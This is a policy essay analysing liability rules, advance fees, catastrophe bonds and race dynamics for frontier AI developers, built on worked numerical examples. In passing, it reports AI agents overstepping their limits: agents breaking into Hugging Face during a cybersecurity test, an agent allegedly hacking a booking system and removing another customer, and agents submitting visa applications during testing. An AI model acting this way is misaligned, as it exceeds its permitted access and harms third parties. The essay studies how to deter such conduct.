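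Paying the charge also leaves the developer with less to lose, since it has only 4 left after one incident. If it continues without new funds, it can lose at most 4 per incident or catastrophe, and it chooses *x* = 0.88. A court that has just found a system dangerous would therefore need to recall the system or make the developer raise more money before continuing.

Recent incidents suggest that warnings may not be rare, but that courts would struggle to interpret them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Australia, Axios reports, a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, whose loss was a missed class. Under Weil's formula, the punitive award would depend on whether measures that prevent such behaviour would also reduce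 the risk of catastrophe, which is a research question.

### Making rivals share the bill

In October 2025, Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed that when a frontier AI developer can't pay all the damages it owes, other developers should cover the rest. He calls this shared residual liability. It resembles the guaranty associations in most American states, through which surviving insurers cover the claims of a failed insurer's customers. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is, according to a formula based on factors such as its computing power and AI revenue.

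Suppose there are five developers like the one in the example, each with assets of 20. If one causes a catastrophe, it pays 20 and the other four together pay 80, so the victims receive full compensation. But the developer at fault still loses only 20, so it still chooses *x* = 0.9 when acting alone.

Any added deterrence must come from the developer's peers. If all five developers choose 0.9, each expects to pay 1.08 for its own catastrophes and 4.32 for those of its rivals, ignoring the chance of two catastrophes together. Each earns 5.94, so it keeps 0.54. If all five chose 0.5, each would keep 1.5, so the group has the right incentive. But any one developer would gain 0.96 by going back to 0.9 while the others stayed at 0.5, and this would cost each of the other four 0.48.

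The four rivals would together pay up to 1.92 to stop it. But if watching the firm cost 0.6, no rival would do so alone, and each might hope that another would. Friedman expects firms to solve this by agreeing on safety standards and outside audits, or by forming a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done. A mutual that charged each member 4.8 per unit of *x* would bring them all back to 0.5.

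AI developers in a mutual would find it difficult to monitor each other. They have the expertise and can test each other's released models, but much of the danger arises before release. No rival could have watched the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, for example. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, observe that developers often keep their training data and system designs secret. A mutual of law firms has some record of which members are careless because they face ordinary malpractice claims, but there would be no such record for AI catastrophes.

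Even if rivals discovered a problem, they might have little power to fix it. An ordinary insurer can refuse to cover a reckless customer, but under shared residual liability the other firms must pay even if the reckless one refuses to join their mutual or accept an audit. They would need a right to inspect it and a way to penalise it, and Friedman leaves most such arrangements to the firms. He thinks genuine safety agreements would survive antitrust review, but suggests an explicit exemption. A broad exemption would also make it easier for firms to restrict output in order to raise prices.

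The formula for dividing the bill could reduce *x* more than the monitoring does. With five firms, an equal share of the 80 already takes all of a rival's assets, so the formula can't charge a riskier firm more. If there are ten firms with 20 each, and they divide the 80 in proportion to their levels of *x*, each firm can lower its share of the others' bills by reducing its own *x*. They all choose an *x* of about 0.54, even without monitoring.

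This works much like a flat tax on *x*. Neither gives a developer a reason to take precautions, because testing its system more carefully does not reduce its computing power or revenue. A regulator that can measure *x* could tax it directly, without waiting for a catastrophe.

The table compares these rules for developers with assets of 20 and no available precautions against the catastrophe.

| Rule | Level *x* | Victims receive after a catastrophe | Social value per developer |
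|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strict liability | 0.9 | 20 | 0.54 |
| Strict liability and 16 per warning incident | 0.5 | 20 | 1.5 |
| The same, if a filter can hide the warnings | 0.82 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Shared liability, five firms, no monitoring | 0.9 | 100 | 0.54 |
| Shared liability, ten firms, shares based on *x* | 0.54 | 100 | 1.49 |

A firm might take more risk if it expects its rivals to pay. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay only after the firm at fault has spent everything it has. He also considers sparing a firm that is close to a safety breakthrough. The firm in the example would go from 0.9 to 0.95 if its rivals started paying after the first 10. He argues that recklessness would at least give rivals more reason to intervene, and that the public already bears this cost when a firm cannot pay.

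Under joint liability, Friedman's concern about losing a valuable firm applies even more strongly to the firm's rivals. If five firms shared liability, a single catastrophe would take everything from all of them, including the most careful. Their combined assets still wouldn't cover the largest disasters. When a reader suggested joint liability in 2024, Weil replied that it raises the largest harm victims can be compensated for by less than a factor of ten, and does nothing if no one is left to sue.

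### Developers, operators and the firms between them

An AI system that causes harm has often passed through several companies. One may have built the model, another adapted it and a third used it to treat patients or design bridges. De Chiara and colleagues compare liability for the developer with liability for the operator, the person or firm that acts on the system's advice.

In their model, an operator chooses between a safe activity and a risky one. The AI system's advice is sometimes a hallucination, meaning a plausible but unfounded answer. The operator can pay to check the advice, and the developer can spend money to make the system more reliable. Buyers can't see how much the developer has spent, so the developer can't charge more for a more reliable system.

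An operator that bears the full liability checks an AI system's advice whenever doing so benefits society on balance, but the developer then spends nothing on reliability. If the developer is liable, it invests in reliability, but operators have less reason to check. Operators still care about their reputations, so an operator may avoid a useful system because it knows it won't check the advice once someone else is liable.

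In one numerical example, the risky activity earns the operator 4. It goes wrong 30% of the time, which causes harm of 20 to others and costs the operator 4 in reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The paper's formulas imply that operator liability is better when the technology's basic reliability is between about 14% and 65%, and that developer liability is better above that range. At 50% reliability, the two firms' combined profits after damages are 1.12 under operator liability and 0.99 under developer liability. At 80%, they are 2.04 and 2.19. The best rule may therefore change as AI becomes more reliable.

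A mixed rule could make the developer liable only if the operator had checked the advice. De Chiara and colleagues find that this leaves fewer cases in which operator liability is best. But operators would have to prove that they checked, and some would check only to escape liability. In a related model by Chen and Hua, the developer chooses both how much to invest in safety and how much control to leave to the user.

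De Chiara and colleagues assume that whoever is liable can pay, but many operators are small and may be unable to. In their example, an operator that could pay only 2 of the 20 in damages would follow favourable advice without checking it. They cite Hay and Spier (2005), who found that making the manufacturer liable for whatever the user cannot pay may then be desirable. For AI, this would mean pursuing the operator first and the developer for the rest, although a catastrophe could bankrupt both.

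*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives another reason not to place the whole burden on downstream firms, though it studies minimum safety standards instead of liability. In its setup, a developer builds a general-purpose model to some level of safety, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

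In the simplest case, with revenue shared equally, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach 0.49. The developer does no safety work, because it knows the specialist must meet the standard anyway. The specialist stops at 0.49, so the rule makes the product slightly less safe. The paper's formulas imply that a weaker standard does more damage. A standard of 0.38, for example, reduces safety to that level, nearly a quarter below the unregulated 0.5.

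If a rule instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, the product is twice as safe and both firms are better off. Each firm gains from the other's safety work but can't rely on the other to do it without a rule. This result depends on customers paying for safety, which they have little reason to do when the harm falls on strangers. The model also leaves out lawsuits, so it supports developer liability only by analogy. But like the model of De Chiara and colleagues, it suggests that developers do less safety work when only downstream firms are responsible.

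Developer liability is harder to apply to open models. If a business builds an agent on a freely available model hosted by a cloud company, the model's developer may have no contract with the business and no way to correct the agent. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share if their choices contribute to the harm.

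### US liability policy in 2026

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI harms. Victims rely mainly on state tort and consumer law, which their cases are beginning to test. By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. In a case against Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot Character.AI, a court treated the language model as a product instead of a service and let product liability claims proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that this opens the way to strict liability for defective AI products. Plaintiffs would still have to show a defect in the design or the warnings, so strict liability would not cover every harm.

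More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in. They could bring cases under existing consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws.

In March 2026, the White House published legislative recommendations asking Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The Verge Today's *Trump new ai policy framework* (2026) quotes a passage saying that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". Since tort law is mostly state law, the wording of any such statute could decide whether victims can still sue developers and whether states could adopt Weil's proposals. In April, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office, argued for a single national framework with a duty of care, which would require technology companies to prevent foreseeable harm.

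In October, the Trump administration backed liability as a way to keep AI safe. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks supported making developers financially responsible for the safety of their products. Both considered existing liability law more effective than new regulation, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】特朗普擬以法律責任約束AI行業，失控模型責任問題成焦點* (2026). President Trump opposed new safety rules and said the Justice Department should step in if AI models went out of control.

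Legal experts doubted that existing law was sufficient. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security said it was unsettled whether AI companies have a legal duty to prevent their models from causing harm, and whether users are liable for the instructions they give. Computer crime law is an uncertain basis for federal action because it mostly punishes intentional access, and a developer may not have intended its agents to break in. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that members of Congress were drafting bills. Eastland (2026) expects conflict over who will pay, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

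Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took a firmer line on 17 October, saying of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up on 4 October to recommend how to oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force was also considering mandatory incident reports, partly because Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a government website during testing.

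Mandatory reporting would help a scheme like Weil's, because a developer that expects to pay for each warning has a reason to hide it. Voluntary promises may also affect lawsuits. On 29 September, several leading AI companies signed a White House accord on safety. Schildkraut (2026), in *White House AI Accord Could Reshape Reasonable Care*, raises the possibility that the accord will change what courts expect of a careful developer. If it does, a victim could cite a broken promise as evidence of negligence.

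Under existing law, the developer in the running example would still be at *x* = 1 if the victims cannot prove negligence, and at 0.9 if they don't have to. Charging for near misses or making rivals pay would probably require new legislation. The task force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations.

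## Charging for catastrophic risk in advance

If a catastrophe bankrupts a developer, a court cannot collect damages from it. A government can avoid this problem by collecting a fee before training starts. Cristian Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory scheme of this kind in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*. Developers would pay a fee based on the harm they might cause, and in return the government would cover losses too large for private insurers. Under two other proposals, developers would instead pay investors by issuing bonds, and the investors would lose their money if an AI catastrophe occurred.

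### A fee for each training run

Trout's scheme would cover every developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of effective compute. Effective compute is the number of calculations in the training run, multiplied by a factor for how efficient the algorithms are. The developer would pay a fee for each run, and the fee would rise with effective compute.

A government agency would estimate the cost of various disasters. It would then survey experts and developers on how likely each disaster is within a given time, for a model trained with a given amount of compute. In the simplest version, the fee would be each disaster's probability times its cost, summed over all the disasters. The agency would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps yearly, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. Only developers that had answered the latest survey could train a new frontier model.

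In the running example, a single disaster costs 100, and *x* can stand for effective compute. If the survey estimate matches the true probability of disaster, 0.06*x*, the fee is 6 per unit and the developer chooses *x* = 0.5. If the estimate is 0.04*x*, the fee is 4 per unit and the developer chooses *x* = 0.67. Social value is then 1.33 instead of 1.5, so a fee based on a survey that underestimates the risk by a third still achieves most of the possible gain.

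A much larger error could leave society worse off than it would be with no scheme. Under strict liability, a developer with assets of 20 expects to lose 1.2 per unit and chooses 0.9. If the scheme took over all of the developer's liability and the survey estimated the risk at 0.01*x*, the developer would pay only 1 per unit and choose 0.92.

The fee's timing is also a weakness. The developer pays before training the model, so if tests later reveal a danger, the fee no longer affects the decision to release it. A partial refund for models that developers withhold would help, but Trout does not propose one.

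### Rewarding honest answers

A sponsor can usually encourage careful forecasts by paying forecasters who turn out to be right. This doesn't work for a catastrophe that may be decades away and might leave nobody to pay or be paid. Trout instead uses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer. An estimate scores well if it is more common than respondents predicted:

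score = ln(actual share giving this answer / average predicted share).

The average here is a geometric mean. Respondents also earn a separate score for accurate predictions.

Suppose respondents choose between two estimates of the chance of catastrophe at *x* = 1. Those who have seen worrying evidence believe the chance is 7%, and those who have seen reassuring evidence believe it is 2%. Everyone knows that either 80% or 20% of respondents have seen worrying evidence, and initially considers the two equally likely.

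A respondent who has seen worrying evidence now thinks there is an 80% chance that most others have too, and so predicts that 68% will answer 7%. A respondent who has seen reassuring evidence predicts that 32% will. If worrying evidence is widespread and everyone is honest, 80% answer 7%, compared with an average prediction of 58.5%. Answering 7% then scores ln(0.80/0.585) = 0.313, while answering 2% scores −0.621. If worrying evidence is rare, the scores are reversed.

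The worried respondent therefore expects a score of 0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 0.621 = 0.126 from answering honestly, and −0.434 from answering 2%. Honest answers score higher because people take their own evidence as a sign of what others have seen, so those who hold a view expect it to be more common than the group as a whole predicts.

Trout does not specify how the agency should combine the answers. If it averages them, and 80% of the answers are 7% while the other 20% are 2%, the estimate is 6% and the fee is 6 per unit.

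### Developers' stake in low answers

Developers have a reason to lie because they pay the fee. Suppose there are 50 respondents, and one developer answers 2% when it believes 7%. This lowers the average by 0.1 percentage points and the fee by 0.1 per unit, which saves the developer $50 million at *x* = 0.5. The lie also lowers its expected score by 0.56, so the agency would have to pay about $90 million per point of score to make honesty worthwhile. If everyone were paid at that rate, an academic whose honest answer was rarer than expected would owe more than $50 million.

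Trout suggests either greatly increasing the reward or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The second option is much cheaper, but it lets each developer influence its rivals' fees. Trout sees this as a defence against collusion, since a developer that breaks an agreement to give low answers raises its competitors' costs. But it also gives developers an incentive to exaggerate the risk.

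If five developers among the 50 respondents managed to collude, each would save about $200 million, but *x* would rise only from 0.5 to 0.53. The scheme can therefore tolerate some dishonest developers if most of the other respondents are independent. Independent respondents may be hard to find, because many of those who know most about frontier systems work for the developers or own shares in them.

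Collusion among all the respondents would be much more serious. If everyone answered 2% and predicted that everyone else would too, the actual and predicted shares would match, so nobody's score would fall. The fee would fall to 2 per unit and *x* would rise to 0.83. Trout proposes fining colluders heavily and rewarding whistleblowers.

Trout would also ban participants from running their own surveys of experts just before the official one. If everyone knew that 80% of the experts would answer 7%, they would predict that, and both answers would score zero. Repeating the official survey could cause the same problem, because last year's answers are a good guide to this year's. The agency could keep individual answers secret, but it would have to publish the fees, which would roughly reveal the average answer.

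Even honest respondents may be wrong. Experts who rely on the same tests and published research can share an error, and the scoring rule rewards honesty rather than accuracy. In nuclear power, for example, the Rasmussen Report, a 1975 US government study, estimated that a reactor would suffer serious core damage once in 20,000 years of operation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites a 1981 study that inferred from insurance premiums that insurers expected such damage about once in 400 years. A later analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

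The insurers had some advantages in this comparison, since by 1981 they had seen the accident at Three Mile Island, and premiums usually include a margin for uncertainty. But if experts underestimated AI risk by the same factor of 50, the fee in the running example would be only 0.12 per unit, and the developer would go to 0.99.

### What nuclear operators paid for

The US government has charged for catastrophic risk before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear operators to carry private insurance and promised government cover for larger losses. In return, each operator paid an indemnity fee equal to its plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier. Trout argues that this fee could have encouraged care only in choosing the plant's output when designing it.

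Like the flat tax in the first section, a fee based only on size gives a developer no reason to take the precautions that cost 1 per unit of *x* and cut the risk by two thirds. Trout's own fee has the same weakness if the survey questions describe models only by size, as Trout's sample question does.

To reward care, the survey would need separate questions about each developer. A careful developer's fee would then fall from 6 to 2 per unit, so it would take the precautions and choose *x* = 0.75, the best level. However, respondents would have to know how careful each developer is. The developer knows this best, but the agency would ignore its answer to remove the temptation to lie.

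Private nuclear insurers got closer to a risk-based charge. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sends engineers to inspect and rate each site, and adds a surcharge to the premium if they find more risk. The ratings correlate with government inspection reports and with the industry's own safety index. Trout (2025) takes this as evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster if they recognise the danger. They had not recognised the danger of terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion.

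Insurers provide only a small layer of nuclear coverage, however. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a first layer of about $500 million from insurers, a second of about $13 billion from the nuclear industry as a whole, and government coverage for losses beyond that.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends a similar structure for AI. Developers alone would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and would have to insure against them. The government's indemnity scheme would cover anything uninsurable. Trout argues that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would only make developers do less, not take more care. But in the running example, the charge is mainly meant to make the developer do less.

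### Spending the fees on safety research

Trout would use some of the fee revenue to help developers pay for safety research. One developer's discovery can reduce risk for all of them, so each would prefer that the others pay. With a common fee, research that lowered the risk from 0.06*x* to 0.05*x* would raise every developer's profit by about $540 million once the survey reflected it, but a developer deciding alone would count only its own gain.

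To correct this, the government would top up private contributions through quadratic finance, a method from Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. The total a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

If four developers each give a project $1 million, it receives $16 million, of which $12 million comes from the government. If only one developer contributes, giving $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula rewards projects that many developers find useful.

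Suppose each dollar of research is worth 30 cents to each of the four developers. Together they gain $1.20, so the research is worth doing, but no developer would pay for it alone. Under the formula, when all four give the same amount, an extra dollar from one developer increases the total by $4. That increase is worth $1.20 to that developer, so it has reason to give more.

The formula also creates an opportunity for fraud. A developer that split $4 million among four false names would get $12 million from the government. Developers could also agree to support each other's projects to increase the top-ups. Trout recommends defences against both, and they would have to be strong.

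Returning money to the industry does not necessarily weaken the fee. The top-up depends on what a developer contributes to research, so a developer that goes from *x* = 0.5 to 0.6 pays a higher fee but gets no more support.

### Selling the risk to investors

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a charge set largely by financial markets. The proposal is based on catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. A developer would set up a separate company to sell bonds to hedge funds and other large investors. That company would keep the investors' money in safe assets, and the developer would pay the investors a regular coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the losses. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bonds matured.

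Defining a catastrophe involves a trade-off between speed and accuracy. The bond could pay after a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event may be a poor measure of harm. The bond could also pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, though careful developers would then help pay for losses caused by careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

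Each developer's coupon would include a surcharge based on an independent safety index that combines audits with tests for dangerous capabilities. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand a coupon of 10–14%, because the risk is new and hard to estimate. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, their payments would support bonds worth $350–500 million in total.

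In the running example, suppose a developer issues a bond of 20 that pays out after the catastrophe. Investors expect to lose 0.06*x* × 20 = 1.2*x*. If the coupon exactly compensates them, the developer pays 1.2 per unit of *x* and chooses *x* = 0.9. A fairly priced bond of 100 would reduce *x* to 0.5, so the size of the bond matters as well as its price.

The bond's effect also depends on whether it pays in addition to the developer or in its place. A developer with assets of 20 already expects to lose 1.2 per unit under strict liability, so a fairly priced bond that paid in its place would leave its choice at 0.9. If the developer remained liable as well, it would expect to pay 2.4 per unit and would choose 0.8.

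AI Frontiers' figures imply a coupon of five to seven times the expected loss. At five times, a bond of 20 would cost 6 per unit and the developer would choose 0.5. At seven times, it would cost 8.4 and the developer would choose 0.3. A high coupon can make up for a small bond, but the two would lead the developer to the right choice only by coincidence. A developer would not willingly pay 6 per unit to avoid an expected loss of 1.2, so the government would have to require the bonds. AI Frontiers suggests making them a condition of a licence.

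| Charge in advance | Cost per unit of *x* | Level *x* | Social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee, survey finds the true risk of 0.06*x* | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fee, survey finds 0.04*x* | 4 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Fee, survey finds 0.02*x* | 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Bond of 20 at a fair price | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Bond of 20 at five times the expected loss | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bond of 100 at a fair price | 6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
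| Bond of 0.5 at seven times the expected loss | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The last row gives one developer the largest bond total that AI Frontiers initially expects from five developers combined. Even that total would do very little against a harm of 100. AI Frontiers says the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, which would still be small. One obstacle is that an AI catastrophe would probably also bring down technology shares, so investors would lose on the bonds just as their other investments fell. Trout and colleagues add that investors know much less than developers about the risk, and that bonds cannot replace inspections and audits.

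The safety index has the same problem of scale. With a fairly priced bond of 20, the precautions in the example would save the developer only 0.8 per unit, less than they cost.

A related proposal, for AI risk bonds, addresses unpredictable behaviour in current systems, such as an agent exploiting a loophole in its instructions. Each developer would define in advance what counts as a loss, and independent auditors would rate how harmful and how predictable its system is. If the loss occurred, the bond investors' money would go directly to the victims.

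The model behind this proposal shows how ratings would affect the coupon. Let *P* be the chance that investors lose everything, *r* the gross return on a safe investment and *a* the investors' aversion to risk. To buy the bond, investors need a gross return of

*R* = (1/*a*) ln[(1 − *P*)/(e^(−*ar*) − *P*)].

If *a* is 1 and safe investments earn 4%, investors want a return of about 8% when the chance of loss is 2%, and about 16% when it is 6%. They accept a lower return if the system has better expected results, or if it is more predictable and its expected result is better than the level that triggers a loss.

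The proposal relies on investors to reject badly chosen definitions of a loss, but investors' interests differ from those of victims. Under the model's formula, a developer can lower *P*, and therefore pay less, by defining a loss so narrowly that the bond rarely pays out. Investors have no reason to object to a narrow definition, though they may object to a vague one. A regulator that wanted these bonds to protect the public would have to set the definition itself.

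### What private insurers cover

In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, released optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reports that the insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion, which applies to any claim arising from anyone's use of AI. According to Trout and colleagues, US regulators have approved over 80% of the AI exclusions that insurers have filed. However, AIG told regulators it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions it had filed, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

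Many older policies still cover AI losses. For example, product liability insurance may cover accidents involving self-driving vehicles, and employment insurance may cover discrimination by a hiring tool, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026). Some cyber insurers now explicitly cover attacks that use AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. The policy may pay nothing if a company's own AI agent deletes its data, because there was no intruder.

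Existing specialist AI insurance policies are small. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re's policy for AI errors covers up to $50 million. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. In the running example, a fair premium for $50 million of cover would be at most $3 million, far too little to affect a developer that earns billions.

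Trout (2025) estimates that private insurers could provide a single company with at most about $20 billion of cover. Insurers worry most about receiving many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said the industry could absorb a loss of $400–500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from an error in one widely used model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses use. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude failures of these underlying models from ordinary policies for now and cover them separately.

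Separate insurance cover would probably need government help. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls on Congress to prepare a federal backstop like the one for nuclear power. Trout (2025) would require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together, and would not let them meet the requirement through subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a larger market for AI insurance.

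A backstop that costs developers nothing would weaken deterrence. After the 2001 attacks, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from terrorism, but it collects money from them only after an attack and at essentially flat rates. Trout (2025) cites evidence that this made insurers less careful than those in comparable countries. The developer in the running example would return to *x* = 1 if the government covered it for free.

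### If no one is left to pay

Human extinction would leave no government to cover the loss and no one to collect compensation. Trout (2025) accepts this and describes the payment in such cases as a Pigouvian tax, not insurance. The tax can still deter the developer because the developer pays it before training the model. In the running example, a fee of 6 per unit leads to *x* = 0.5 whether or not anyone would survive the catastrophe.

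A bond cannot price this risk in the same way. Investors have no reason to charge for losing money that nobody would be alive to spend, so the market price would reflect only catastrophes they might survive. AI Frontiers expects its safety index to reduce the risk of extinction anyway, because it would reward precautions against disasters of every size.

A government that charged for extinction would need to put a price on it. At the earlier figure of $10 million per life, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. If the chance of extinction at *x* = 1 were above about one in seven million, the fee would stop the developer in the running example from starting at all. If the chance were one in a hundred million, the fee would be only 0.8 per unit and the developer would go to *x* = 0.93. No survey can reliably distinguish between chances this small, so nobody knows whether the fee at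 this price would amount to a ban or a minor cost.

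## Corrective charges when several developers race

Most of the calculations so far involved a developer without rivals. Competition gives a developer another reason to hurry, because getting ahead lets it take business from its rivals. A tax that covers only the harm to the public is then too low.

Suppose two developers like the one in the running example compete. Each earns 12*x* − 6*x*², plus 3 for every unit by which it is ahead of the other, and loses 3 for every unit by which it is behind. This extra money only moves from one developer to the other, so society gains nothing from it. Under a tax of 6 per unit, each developer stops where 15 − 12*x* = 6, at *x* = 0.75 instead of 0.5. Social value per developer is then 1.125 instead of 1.5. The right tax is 9 per unit, of which 6 is for the harm to the public and 3 for the business taken from the rival.

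### Three developers in one race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to a possible "takeoff period", which begins when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Three developers each decide what share of their computing power to use to make their systems more capable. Each uses another 5% for safety research and the remainder to serve customers.

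Moving faster is dangerous in this model because safety knowledge builds up month by month. A slower developer has more of it when it reaches each level of capability, although it also spends longer at each level. With Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level by almost two thirds. A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out the payoffs of all of them.

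A developer that finishes after *T* months has an expected payoff of

e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + *p*Π).

*H* is the industry's cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, and e^(−*H*) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The discount rate *r* is 0.25% a month. *B* is the firm's value without Π, the prize for commercial leadership, which the firm wins with probability *p*. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against each rival by e^*κ*. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a developer a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if it had no lead.

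If one of *N* level developers finishes a month earlier, it gains a fraction *r* of its payoff because the payoff arrives sooner. Its chance of winning also rises by *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*², which increases its payoff by the fraction *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = Π/(Π + *NB*) is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers and *π* = 0.5, the total gain is 0.25% + 2.5% = 2.75% of the payoff.

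Let *V* be the amount by which the industry's cumulative hazard would fall if every developer took a month longer. A developer that delays alone achieves only 1/*N* of this, since it slows only one of *N* sources of danger. It therefore accepts the delay only if *V*/*N* is at least as large as the gain it gives up, which means

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Under a common rule that slows everyone equally, the developers get all of *V* and nobody loses ground to a rival. The only drawback is that the payoff comes later, so the delay is worthwhile if *V* ≥ *r*. With Gan's numbers, a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if *V* is at least 8.3%, whereas a common rule would impose the delay if *V* were at least 0.25%.

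The racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The best common rule cuts that share to 0.06%, which lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the risk would be 47%.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into research, then sets *κ* so that this is their best choice. The model therefore calculates how strong the competition must be to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that developers would race this fast.

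The case for delay also depends on safety research making progress. Without progress, more time would only mean more exposure to danger, and Gan finds that even a common rule would not slow development in that case.

### Which incentive to remove first

A racing developer goes faster than the common rule would allow because it ignores the danger that its research poses to its rivals' payoffs and because it competes with them for the prize. If each developer fully counted the danger of its research, as it would if it were liable for its rivals' losses and could pay for them, the level of *V* at which it accepts a delay would fall from 8.3% to 2.75%, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to 33%. If developers still ignored the danger to their rivals' payoffs but a lottery decided who won the prize, the level would fall to 0.75% and the risk to 12%.

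How much the contest seems to matter therefore depends on when one removes it. Removing it first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from 75% to 6%. Removing it second lowers the risk from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of the total. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much safety to make up for anything it gives up, including its chance of the prize.

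Gan also considers a scenario in which full speed carries a 25% risk, which the common rule lowers to about 4%. Ending the contest accounts for 69% of this reduction if done first and 20% if done second. Ending the contest alone would therefore leave a risk of about 10%, while only making each developer count its own hazard in full would leave about 8%. Neither remedy has much of an advantage here, whereas in the more dangerous scenario it is clearly better to end the contest first.

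### A charge for finishing early

Gan does not propose a charge, but the same conditions show how large one would have to be. Suppose a developer loses a fraction *c* of its payoff for each month by which it finishes before a target date. Finishing a month earlier now gains it *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* − *c*. For developers to stop where the common rule would, at *V* = *r*, this gain must equal *r*/*N*. The charge is therefore

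*c* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N* − *r*/*N*.

With Gan's numbers, this is 0.25% + 2.5% − 0.08%, or about 2.7% of the payoff per month. For a developer with a $1 trillion payoff, finishing one month early would cost about $27 billion.

The same calculation gives the charge equivalent to removing either incentive. Each charge applies only to months before the finish shown.

| What makes developers hurry | *V* at which they accept a delay | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe | Equivalent charge per month |
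|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and ignored hazard | 8.3% | 18 | 75% | None |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 37 | 33% | 1.8% |
| Ignored hazard only | 0.75% | 55 | 12% | 2.5% |
| Neither, as under a common rule | 0.25% | 69 | 6% | 2.7% |

If the charge works, nobody finishes early and the charge raises no money. A developer that finished in month 18 anyway would lose about three quarters of its payoff. The charge must stop at the target date. If it continued, a developer could do better by falling far behind its rivals. It would soon have little chance of the prize left to lose, but each further month of delay would still save it 2.7%.

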